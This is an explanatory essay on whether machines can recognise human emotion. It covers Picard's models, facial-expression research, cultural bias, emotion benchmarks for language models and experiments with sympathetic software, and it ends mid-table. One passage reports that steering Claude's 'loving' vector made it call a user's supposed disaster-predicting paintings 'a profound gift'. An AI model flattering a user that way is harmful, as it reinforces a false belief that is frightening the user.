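Some researchers label recordings with a short list of basic emotions. Picard noted in 1995 that theorists had proposed between two and twenty of these, most often fear, anger, sadness and joy. Other researchers rate each feeling on scales, usually valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Frustration, for example, is unpleasant and excited. The arousal scale suits signals such as skin conductance. But the two scales blur distinctions that a companion may need. A lonely user and a bored user are both calm and mildly unhappy, but they probably need different replies.

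In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any facial movement down into numbered "action units", each tied to a muscle or group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The system itself describes only movement. A separate set of rules links combinations of units to emotions. It links units 6 and 12 together to happiness, and lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips to anger.

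Computers detect facial movements fairly well. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of whether faces reveal emotion, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reported that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. On everyday pictures, in a 2017 contest between 38 programs, accuracy fell below 83%, and a stricter score that penalises both missed movements and false alarms stayed below 0.65 out of 1. Those results are old by the standards of computer vision, and Barrett and colleagues expected the programs to improve. But even a perfect program of this kind would identify only the movement, such as lowered brows. Someone would still have to decide whether the person was angry, concentrating or reacting to bright sunlight.

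### Picard's model with numbers in it

Picard proposed a hidden Markov model for this kind of inference but gave no numbers for it. The numbers below are invented so that readers can follow an example from start to finish. The computer detects a piano pupil's raised voice and then a smile.

| | Interest | Distress | Joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a raised voice in this state | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
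| Probability of a smile in this state | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Next state, if the pupil is interested now | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Next state, if the pupil is distressed now | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Next state, if the pupil is joyful now | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

When the pupil raises her voice, the computer multiplies the first row by the second. This gives 0.15 for interest, 0.18 for distress and 0.14 for joy. Dividing each by their total, 0.47, gives probabilities of 32%, 38% and 30%. Distress is the best guess, but there is a 62% chance that it is wrong.

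Then she smiles. The computer calculates a product for each of the nine possible sequences of two states. Joy followed by joy scores highest, at 0.14 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.067. Interest followed by interest scores 0.15 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.027, and distress followed by distress scores 0.18 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.022. The best explanation is now that she was delighted all along and had raised her voice in triumph, though this sequence has a probability of only 35%. Distress was the most likely reading of the first moment before she smiled, but it is now the least likely, at 27%, so a teacher that acted on its first guess might have consoled a happy child.

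If the pupil has instead just played a lot of wrong notes, the starting probabilities might be 0.3 for interest, 0.6 for distress and 0.1 for joy. The same raised voice now makes distress 69% likely, and the smile no longer overturns that guess, because the most probable sequence becomes distress followed by distress. Her voice and smile are the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the computer's information about her playing, which a better microphone wouldn't have provided.

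Picard recognized this, and wanted a personal computer to take account of whether its owner was climbing stairs or sitting in a room that had just warmed up. She also wanted it to use information about the owner's circumstances. For example, someone with a lot of money in the stock market may be unusually anxious when prices fall.

### The mouse that stuck

Picard's group later tried hidden Markov models on real people. In *Frustrating the User On Purpose*, Scheirer, Fernandez and colleagues recruited 36 students for what they called a visual cognition game. Each screen showed several kinds of items, and the student had to click on the most numerous kind. Everyone got $10 and the best player was to get $100, so speed mattered. At irregular intervals the mouse appeared to stop working. If a student asked, the experimenter replied casually that it stuck sometimes and told them to keep going.

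Sensors on the fingers of the other hand recorded skin conductance and blood flow, which also gives the pulse. The researchers labelled the recordings according to the time since the mouse last failed. They skipped the first second, because the body takes time to react, and labelled the next ten seconds "frustration". They left the following five seconds unlabelled, because nobody could say when the feeling ended, and labelled the rest "non-frustration" until the next failure. For each student, they trained models on one or two sessions of play and tested them on another.

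The models labelled 67.4% of the test data correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, and did better than chance for 22 of the 24 students who had provided enough data to analyse. Another 12 had provided too little. Accuracy was about 82% on the training data, which means much of what the models had learned about a student didn't carry over to that student's next session.

The 67.4% figure is probably too high. For each student, Scheirer and colleagues tried 32 versions of the model and kept the one that did best on the test session. With that many attempts, some would score well by luck. The 50% baseline is also easy to beat if one label is more common than the other. If 60% of a session counted as smooth, a program that always answered "smooth" would be right 60% of the time without measuring anything. The researchers noted that a fairer comparison would account for how often each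 label occurs and how long it lasts.

They also looked at how often students clicked during a freeze, which may be more useful than the sensor readings. Some students clicked rapidly and some hardly at all, so a lack of clicking showed little. But bursts of clicks occurred only when the game had stalled, partly because a click that worked moved the game on. Still, a program can count clicks without attaching anything to the skin, and a burst also shows what the person is annoyed about.

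### Whose answer counts as correct

Engineers score a classifier against labels they call "ground truth". At MIT, Scheirer and colleagues based these labels on when a faulty mouse failed during a game. Stopping the game to ask students how they felt would have disturbed the experiment, and the researchers considered people's reports of negative emotions unreliable anyway. They acknowledged that a student might have shrugged off a failure or been upset by a stray thought between failures. In a companion experiment, delays left users more frustrated than a control group without them, so the labels were probably right on average, though they could still be wrong about a given student at a given moment.

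More often, the ground truth is the label observers give. Suppose ten people watch a video of a waiter smiling at a customer near the end of a double shift, and nine label him happy. A classifier that also labels him happy counts as correct, though he may feel tired and sore. Observers' labels are the right ones for an advertiser who wants to know how an actor comes across. But an AI companion meant to tell whether its user is all right has to detect how the user feels, and high agreement with observers doesn't show that it can.

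An alternative is to ask people what they feel. According to Barrett and colleagues, this is the most common measure in research on faces, but it also has gaps. Some people have trouble putting feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia, and people can be in an emotional state without noticing it.

Meta-analyses of hundreds of experiments have also found no set of changes in heart rate, breathing or sweating that reliably marks one emotion. Individual studies often report such a pattern, but it differs from study to study. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it rises in many other states too. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that current instruments may be too crude to detect a consistent pattern.

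In 1995 Picard cited theorists who expected each emotion to have its own bodily pattern, but her plan didn't depend on a universal pattern because she proposed fitting each model to one person. She compared this to speech recognition, where a computer could learn its owner's voice before it could understand strangers. Speech recognition did eventually become good at understanding strangers, but it had an advantage over emotion recognition, which has no equivalent of a transcript for what someone felt. People who listen to a recording can usually agree on what the speaker said, and the speaker will confirm it.

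### Do faces show what people feel?

Barrett and colleagues tested what they called the "common view", that each of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) has its own facial expression. An observer can infer anger from a scowl only if people reliably scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl for other reasons. Both patterns have to hold across situations and populations, and researchers need independent evidence that the people they studied were angry.

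The evidence on reliability is weak. Barrett and colleagues drew on a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face during an average of only 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The strength of the expression correlated with the measure of emotion at an average of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure suggests that differences in expression account for roughly 10% of the differences in measured emotion. Specificity is largely unknown because most studies don't report how often people make the predicted face when they don't have the emotion.

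Smiles are the best-known case. A "Duchenne smile" raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes as well as lifting the lips. It is named after a nineteenth-century French neurologist who believed that people cannot move the muscle around the eye at will, and Picard quoted him on how this exposes a false friend. Later experiments found that people can produce the smile on request when they aren't happy. Happy people also often don't produce it. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, and whether they were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* re-examined research cited as evidence that the smile signals real happiness, and found no single study whose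 findings all supported the idea that it indicates only felt happiness.

The judo result matters for AI companions because people often use them alone. A user with no audience may show little on their face, whatever they feel. Or they may treat the machine as an audience, as Clifford Nass's experiments suggest, and smile at it out of politeness.

In studies across several countries, volunteers who acted out how they would look when angry, afraid or surprised matched the expressions predicted for those emotions much more closely than people did during real emotional episodes. A classifier trained on posed pictures can therefore do very well on other posed pictures but badly on people in everyday life.

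Even professional actors don't always portray an emotion with its stereotypical facial expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity. Raters also judged the emotion differently when they read the scenario along with the photograph.

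Observers also seem to agree less when they name emotions in their own words than when they choose from a list. In 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants, people judging faces or voices from their own culture chose the expected label about 72% of the time for fear and 93% for happiness. Nearly all of these experiments used posed expressions and a short list of words. A list lets people eliminate wrong answers, and they tend to pick words they haven't used yet. In a later study, participants from several countries used their own words. They gave the expected label, or a synonym, about 35% of the time for the face closest to the textbook version of fear and 49% for happiness. The later study used different faces, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is large.

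A classifier with six possible outputs is limited in much the same way as those participants choosing from a short list. It has to label someone squinting at the small print on a medicine bottle as angry, sad or something else on its list, unless its designers have included an option for uncertain cases.

### The defence

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, repeated the statistical summary and got similar results. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its predicted expression was 0.13 when they counted only complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

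*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, pointing out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some relevant studies out of their main analyses, including studies of amusement, which it argues should have counted as happiness. It predicts that the effects would be even larger with those studies included.

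The two sides use "reliably" in different senses, and both can be right. Suppose a man is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments. Suppose also that he scowls in 22% of his angry moments, the review's average, and in 5% of the others, an invented figure. He will scowl 22 times in anger and 45 times for other reasons, such as a headache. A scowl therefore raises the probability that he is angry from 10% to 33%, a real association that a psychologist would be right to report. But a machine that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong two times out of three, and it would miss 78 of his 100 angry moments. A companion could reasonably respond to a scowl by asking what is wrong, but it would be a mistake to assume that he is angry.

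*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* reaches a similar conclusion about an older dispute. It argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right about the view they attack, and disagree much less than they seem to think.

Other defenders have given up the simple version of the common view. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues had already accepted in *Debate* that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and that people also signal feelings through voice, gaze, posture and touch. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner developed this position in an article accompanying the 2019 review. They think people express more than 20 emotions through combinations of face, voice and body, and that these expressions vary with culture and situation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They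 also hold that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful, even if these don't match six emotions one to one, according to the association's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Barrett and colleagues also think facial movements have meaning, but that it depends heavily on context.

Much larger datasets give the defenders' position some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another, and used a neural network to work out which facial movements made up each one. The network also registered actions that are not part of the six textbook expressions, such as putting a hand over the face. This is good evidence that faces carry more information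 than a six-label classifier can use, but a pattern that shows up across tens of thousands of videos may be of little help in reading one user's emotions on a particular occasion.

Some of this research has commercial ties. Hume AI, which sells speech analysis software, lists papers by Cowen and Keltner among the research on its website. Replication by people with no stake in the products would therefore be especially valuable.

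### Cultures, ethnic groups and autistic people

Emotion recognition is probably less accurate for some groups than for others, because the human judges who supply the labels are better at reading people from their own culture. In the 87 experiments that gave judges a list of words, agreement on fear fell from about 72% to 58% when the person expressing it came from another culture, and agreement on happiness fell from 93% to 88%. If a company has its training videos labelled in one country and sells the classifier in another, the classifier will probably repeat some of these errors. The same could happen within a country, between ethnic groups that differ in how they show or read feelings.

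The gap is wider in communities with little exposure to Western media. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, which found little evidence that people everywhere perceive the same emotions in the same faces. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label "fear" as a threat. A machine that mistook a threat for fear could try to soothe someone who was about to attack. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial movements of people in such communities during emotional events, so it is unknown how differently they express emotion.

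Autistic people face a related risk. Jodie's friend thought pacing wasn't helping her, but data from her wristband suggested it was. A classifier trained on other people's judgements would tend to repeat such mistakes. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If 2% of the people in a test are autistic, a classifier could misread every one of them and still score 98%. Developers can only find such errors by measuring accuracy separately for each group, using labels from people in that group rather than from onlookers.

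Treatment programmes commonly teach autistic people to match textbook facial expressions to emotion words. Barrett and colleagues note that this training doesn't carry over well to everyday life. This may be because the faces people make in everyday life seldom look like the textbook ones.

Fitting a model to one person, as Picard proposed, would avoid some of these problems. If the system had learned what pacing means for Jodie, it wouldn't matter that she paces when other people would sit still. But somebody has to tell the system what her pacing means, and a user may give up on a companion that guesses wrong in its first weeks, before it has learned much.

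Such mistakes do more harm when whoever is reading the face has power over the person. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Transportation Security Administration have trained agents to identify terrorists by looking for the textbook expressions. Some laws now restrict automated emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

### Voices, and several signals at once

Most AI companions have no video of their users, but many accept voice input. People convey emotion through voice quality, timing and changes in pitch, and Picard noted that young children understand vocal emotion before they understand the words. Some current AI models process the sound of speech directly rather than only a transcript, so they can in principle use these cues. Hume AI advertises its latest product as "One model, any question, straight from audio."

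As with pictures of faces, the emotion label on a voice recording may not match what the person felt. An actor reading a sentence in an angry voice gives a clear training example, but someone who is really angry may go quiet. A score for recognizing emotion in voices is hard to interpret without knowing whether the speakers were acting and who decided what they felt.

Combining signals should help, as the piano pupil example shows. Her raised voice alone made distress 38% likely. Suppose the computer also detects a frown and, again using invented numbers, that people frown with probability 0.2 when interested, 0.6 when distressed and 0.1 when joyful. The products become 0.030, 0.108 and 0.014, and the probability of distress rises to 71%. Together, the two weak signs are about as informative as knowing about the wrong notes was.

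This works only if each sign adds new information. The waiter at the end of his shift smiles and sounds cheerful because his job requires both. A system that counts his smile and voice as separate evidence will be more confident in its mistaken conclusion that he is happy. Adding his pulse might help, because he can't easily fake it, but carrying plates could also raise it.

Signals can also conflict, as when a user tells a companion "I'm fine" in a flat voice. The user may be hiding something, or may simply talk like that. Scheirer and colleagues expected that even an ideal system would encounter ambiguous cases and would sometimes have to ask its user. They warned that it would need to choose carefully when to ask, since repeatedly asking people whether they are frustrated will soon frustrate them.

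## Reading emotion from words: what tests of language models show

When a user types "I'm fine", a text-based companion has only those words and the user's earlier messages to interpret, without a flat voice or tired face as a clue. Language models can still infer a good deal about feelings from text, without needing an emotion sensor or millions of sentences labeled with the writer's mood.

### How a text predictor picks up emotion

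Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a vast collection of stories, conversations, news and forum posts. Information about how the writer or character feels improves these predictions. Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a frustrated customer, who phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. Similarly, if a post begins "We buried our dog this morning", a sentence about his empty basket is more likely to follow than a joke. Over many such predictions, the model comes to reflect which situations, words and feelings go together. Developers then train it further to play a helpful assistant, and the same associations shape its reply when a user mentions a bereavement.

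Many face classifiers are limited to six emotion labels, but a language model trained on human writing can describe relief mixed with guilt, because people have written about that mixture. However, it has learned most about the feelings people put into words and how they usually express them, and someone who goes quiet when upset leaves little text to learn from.

### Emotion concepts inside the model

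Researchers can look for this knowledge in a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then recorded its activity while it processed the stories, and calculated for each emotion

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

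They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. An emotion concept counts as active in a new text to the extent that the model's activity points in the same direction as that concept's vector.

In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user was equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger and not the user's mood. The danger is arguably what a companion most needs to notice here, but the result also means that these vectors don't simply measure the user's feelings.

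The researchers also wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the message itself, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The emotions active at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those active just before the reply (0.11). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight.

These representations affect the model's replies. One test user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was scared to paint. Claude normally replied that this was probably coincidence and suggested sealing a dated painting in front of a witness as a test. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, Claude called the paintings "a profound gift". Weakening the vector made the reply blunter. The warmer reply was worse because it confirmed the belief that was frightening the user.

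*Functional Emotion Without Character* objects that a model could learn all this from human writing without having an emotional life. Even so, that knowledge is what a companion would use to understand its user.

Other models have similar structures. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work that found representations of users' emotional states arranged in a hierarchy. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a study by Wang and colleagues that traced "emotion circuits", the components that help produce emotional expression in a model's output.

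### Exams written for people

Internal representations don't show how often a model identifies a feeling correctly. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had developed for people. Each model took each test ten times. The human scores come from the developers' first trials of the tests, mostly with university students. The column for random guessing is calculated from the number of answer options.

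| Test | What the test-taker does | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | Mostly names the feeling that a situation would cause | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| Blended emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | Names two feelings from a longer story | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| Emotion management (STEM) | Picks the most effective action for someone in difficulty | 25% | 52% | 78% |
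| Regulating oneself at work (GECo) | Picks the two thoughts they would have when upset | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| Managing others at work (GECo) | Picks what they would do about another person's feelings | 20% | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%. Schlegel and colleagues ran the tests in December 2024 and January 2025 on models such as ChatGPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those models are now old, but the result shows that models had surpassed the average test-taker on this kind of exam by early 2025.

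The gap is probably smaller than it looks. In the self-regulation test, two of the four thoughts are healthy and each healthy choice earns half a point, so guessing scores 50% on average. People scored only 56%. They may know more about coping than that suggests, because they had to choose what they would think, and someone who admits they would blame an unfair boss loses marks. A model has no boss, so it can simply pick the thoughts that psychologists approve of. Schlegel and colleagues also later gave the original tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults recruited online, who averaged 62%.

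The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because the full item lists for the first three tests in the table are on public websites. But the models did best on the self-regulation test, whose items are under copyright. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, unless those items leaked too.

The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Human raters judged that 88% of its scenarios were not very similar to any original, so it wasn't just copying. The new tests were as hard as the originals on average, but individual tests varied a lot. People scored 93% on its emotion management test, compared with 69% on the original, but only 47% on its blended emotions test, compared with 68%. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key, so when most people miss a question, the key may be wrong.

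### What a right answer leaves out

One item in the emotion understanding test reads: "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how people evaluate events. Here the answer is relief, because something unpleasant has ended.

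To answer correctly, a model has to work out that the supervisor was a burden on Alfonso and that the burden is gone. It must also distinguish relief from joy and hope, which are also plausible answers. This requires knowledge about emotion, and a companion without it would be of little use.

But Alfonso exists only in the test sentence, so the usual reaction is correct by definition. A real user might write, "My supervisor left today. Everyone went for drinks. I came home." He may be relieved and tired, disappointed that someone else got the supervisor's job, or too depressed to enjoy good news. If 80% of people in his position feel relieved, a companion that always says "What a relief!" will misread the other 20%, who most need it to notice that something is wrong. The best reply is probably a question, which isn't one of the test's five options.

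The tests of emotion management have a similar problem. In one item, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is particularly friendly, and the options include being friendly himself, concentrating on his work and leaving. Experts decided which option is most effective without being able to ask Surbhi whether he is shy or has already spent a month trying to make friends.

### Tests built for language models

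AI researchers have also written their own tests. *EmoBench* (2024) has 400 hand-written questions in English and Chinese. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes EmoBench as covering both emotional understanding and the use of that understanding. This is an improvement on labelling sentences, but the questions are still about invented people.

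The first version of EQ-Bench used dialogues generated by GPT-4. Its scores closely tracked scores on general reasoning tests, so it was unclear how much it measured emotional intelligence in particular. In the third version, models take part in difficult role-plays, and another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares their replies on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the reply validates or challenges the person appropriately. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each model a strength and estimates the probability that model A beats model B as

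strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

The score is purely relative, because doubling every model's strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The top model could be excellent or just less clumsy than the others, and its rank also depends on which replies Claude prefers.

*HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models directly. It pairs a human reply with a model's reply to the same emotional-support conversation. Human raters, who don't know which is which, and several AI judges score both. The human replies make the models' scores easier to interpret, but the raters are still observing the conversation rather than taking part in it.

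Newer tests go beyond typed words. *EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models that process several kinds of input, on tasks that range from basic emotion recognition to conversations and "socially complex" emotions. *SpeechEQ* (2026) tests whether voice models can use cues beyond the words over several turns of a spoken conversation. *AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues) has models respond to audio and text together, and also judge how empathetic a spoken reply is without relying on a transcript. These tests are closer to how people use voice companions, but adding a voice again raises the question of who decides what the speaker felt.

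### Asking the person who had the feeling

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues judged language models' answers against writers' own words for their feelings. They hid the emotion words in about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, then had models fill them in. One post began "Feeling ___ after getting a role in a movie". The writer, who had no acting experience and worried that the director would find out, had written "afraid", though "excited" would have been a reasonable guess.

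GPT-4o, a 2024 model, guessed the writer's exact word 31% of the time when given no examples to learn from. Its score rose only to 39% when Shu and colleagues also accepted words with the same profile of basic emotions, such as "furious" for "angry". RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, matched GPT-4o on exact words, probably because its developers had trained it to fill in blanks. A model may therefore need little understanding of people to guess the words they commonly use.

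Shu and colleagues then showed three emotion experts 213 posts on which GPT-4o, this time given similar examples, had disagreed with the writer, without telling them which word was whose. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89, though they often disagreed with one another. If experts had supplied the answer key, as they often do, the model would have looked better than the writers at naming the writers' own feelings. The experts may sometimes have been right, since people can misname what they feel, but a companion should have a good reason before it overrules its user about the user's own feelings.

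The best recent test, *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), uses real conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and politics. As they chatted, they tagged their own emotions and recorded what kind of reply they wanted. Pareto, a company that helped build the test, explains in *Introducing AttuneBench* that only the participant knows these things. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tried to predict from the transcripts, turn by turn, what the participants had recorded.

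The models did badly at naming emotions. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's guesses that were right) and recall (R, the share of the participant's tags that the model found):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose a participant tags "nervous" and "ashamed", and a model guesses "nervous", "upset" and "guilty". Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. Ten of the eleven models had an average F1 between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other averaged 0.11. Even with partial credit for near misses, the best score was 0.28, by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

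Some of this is due to the measure. Participants chose from a standard list of 20 words that includes both "jittery" and "nervous" but has no word for sadness or loneliness. Tagging was also optional during the conversation, so a model could lose marks for identifying a feeling that the participant hadn't recorded. Still, all the models were tested with the same list, and the newest and most capable did no better than most of the others.

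The models differed much more in how well they predicted which reply a participant would prefer. At each turn, participants compared the chatbot's original reply, a revised one and one they had written themselves. Given a pair of these replies, Opus 4.7 picked the preferred one 65% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to rank the replies in the wrong order, though for Gemini the tendency was tiny. Three human readers who tried the task on seven of the conversations scored between 50% and 72%, so it is difficult for strangers reading a transcript as well as for models.

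Being good at one of these tasks didn't make a model good at another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at naming emotions but poor at ranking replies. Opus 4.7 was the best at ranking replies but the worst at predicting, from a list of yes-or-no questions, how participants wanted the chatbot to behave. A companion could correctly identify a user's feeling and still give a reply that the user doesn't want. One participant, quoted on the AttuneBench website, told a chatbot, "I don't feel like I've been well guided so far." The reply a user wants may also not help them.

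The models did worse in cases where accuracy matters more for safety. With partial credit, they averaged 0.20 on conversations in which the participant's mood got worse and 0.29 on those in which it improved. They scored 0.20 for participants with a mental health diagnosis and 0.31 for those without, and all 11 models showed this gap. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so their individual habits could account for much of the difference, and Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the word list suits such participants less well. Romantic relationships were the hardest topic, which is a concern for products that people use for romance.

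### Hidden feelings, other cultures and long acquaintance

Emotions are harder to detect when users hide them than when they describe them. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a detector on Claude's internal activity to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. It was right 76% of the time when the character concealed the emotion and 39% when the character talked about something neutral, compared with about 7% for guessing. But each scenario included a description of how the character felt, which real users don't supply. On ordinary documents, the passages that activated the detector most strongly had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of their training examples.

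Mixed feelings are easier to test, and the 85% score on blended emotions suggests that models handle them well when given enough clues. Each story in that test describes what the character thinks, does and feels physically. But a user who has just put a parent into a care home might feel both relief and guilt and write only "Well, that's done."

Researchers have given culture less attention. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the tests they used come from Australia and Switzerland, and that the models' training data is largely Western. All the AttuneBench participants were native English speakers in the United States. Surbhi's best course at his new job might be to introduce himself to everyone, but that could make things worse in a workplace where newcomers wait for senior colleagues to speak first. *EmoBench* has questions in two languages, which makes it easier to study such differences.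 Researchers would still have to check with people in each culture whether the same answer is right.

Long relationships are the biggest gap in these tests, because they are what companions are for. AttuneBench's conversations each took place in one sitting, and many were short. Even within these conversations, the models' accuracy in judging how the chatbot had behaved fell from 87% in the first third to 83% in the last, although their tracking of emotion didn't decline. When Lubrano and colleagues gave the models each participant's psychological profile and starting mood, most did no better overall, even though a companion that has known someone for a year ought to have an advantage over a stranger reading a transcript.

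Sofroniew and colleagues also found no lasting internal activity in Claude that tracks how a person feels throughout a conversation. The model seems to refer back to the earlier text when needed. If a user always types "I'm fine" on the anniversary of her brother's death, the model can infer what she means only if the app stores last year's conversation and includes it, or a good note about it, in the model's input.

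## Does an emotionally responsive machine help people? The experiments

A machine can score well on every test of recognising emotion without helping its user. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give some people a program that responds to their feelings, give others a different program or none, and compare the groups afterwards. They have been running such experiments since the late 1990s.

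### An apology from a computer

In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999), Klein, Moon and Picard told 70 people that they were trying out a new online game and might win $100. Most of the players were MIT students, according to Picard's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. The game was a treasure hunt in a maze, which the researchers had deliberately made boring. For half the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran, as if the connection were slow.

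After five minutes, the computer showed each player one of three questionnaires. The first did not ask about feelings or let players report problems. The second let players vent by describing what had gone wrong and how they felt. The third asked how frustrated they were and responded to the answer. A very frustrated player might read, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." The program then asked whether it had got this right, expressed sympathy, and apologised on behalf of "this computer". There were two kinds of game, which made six groups of 11 or 12 people each.

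Everyone then played again, without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could carry on for up to 20 if they liked. Players who had received the sympathetic questionnaire carried on longest, with a test result of F(2, 64) = 8.00. This statistic is a ratio:

F = variation between the groups ÷ variation within the groups

If the questionnaires made no difference, F would usually be close to 1, and in an experiment of this size it would reach 8 by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2 is the number of questionnaires minus one, and the 64 is the number of players minus the six groups. Players who had vented stayed no longer than players whose feelings the computer had ignored.

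The design was careful for its time. All three questionnaires used friendly language and took about the same time to fill in, so differences in tone or length can't easily explain the result. The chance to complain can't explain it either, because the venting group also had one.

But the program relied on players to report their frustration, and Klein and colleagues listed automatic recognition as a next step. They measured relief by how long people kept playing, reasoning that those who felt better would be more willing to go on using the system that had annoyed them. That measure is open to doubt. Sympathy also lengthened play among people who had suffered no delays, and the experiment found no clear sign that it worked better on those who had, though with a dozen people in each group, it could easily have missed such a difference. Some players may have stayed out of politeness because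 the computer had been polite to them. A longer session with a boring game is also probably not much of a benefit.

Baylor, Warren and colleagues (2005) reported a contrary result in *The impact of frustration-mitigating messages delivered by an interface agent*. They offered students a cinema ticket for completing an online survey, then blocked the questions with an error message. An animated character called Survey Sam apologised, expressed empathy or stayed silent. Students who got either message reported more frustration than students who got silence. They also blamed the program, while the others blamed themselves. The program was at fault, so the messages may have left students more annoyed but with a more accurate view of why. However, the study was small, and only 30 of the 57 students who responded to the invitation finished. If the angriest students gave up when Sam was silent but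 stayed when he spoke, that alone could explain the difference.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because one measured how long people stayed and the other measured how annoyed they said they were. An emotionally responsive machine can make people feel understood, bring them back, or leave them better off, and any of these can happen without the others. Someone might feel understood by a companion, talk to it every night and be just as lonely a year later. The usefulness claim is mainly about whether people end up better off, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

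### A month with Laura

Bickmore and Picard (2005), in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, studied what happens over weeks instead of minutes. They built FitTrack, a "relational agent", to encourage people to exercise. They used the term for a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user.

The 101 participants logged their exercise for a month, wore pedometers, and received progress charts and advice about walking. Two of the three groups also talked for about ten minutes a day with Laura, an animated adviser on their home computers. With one group, Laura made small talk, joked, remembered earlier conversations, sympathised about bad days and asked when they could get together again. With the other, she covered the same exercise plans without the relational behaviour. Users replied by choosing phrases from a menu,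 because software couldn't yet follow free conversation well enough. The program therefore didn't have to detect emotion. If a user picked "I'm not feeling so great", the script supplied "I'm sorry to hear that."

To measure the relationship, Bickmore and Picard used a questionnaire from psychotherapy, the Working Alliance Inventory. A working alliance is the trust and belief that a therapist and client have in each other as partners working towards a result. The inventory scores the bond between them, their agreement on what to do, and their agreement on the goal. Clients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in treatment for problems ranging from depression to alcoholism, so users who formed one with Laura might exercise more.

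| | Laura without relational behaviour | Laura with relational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
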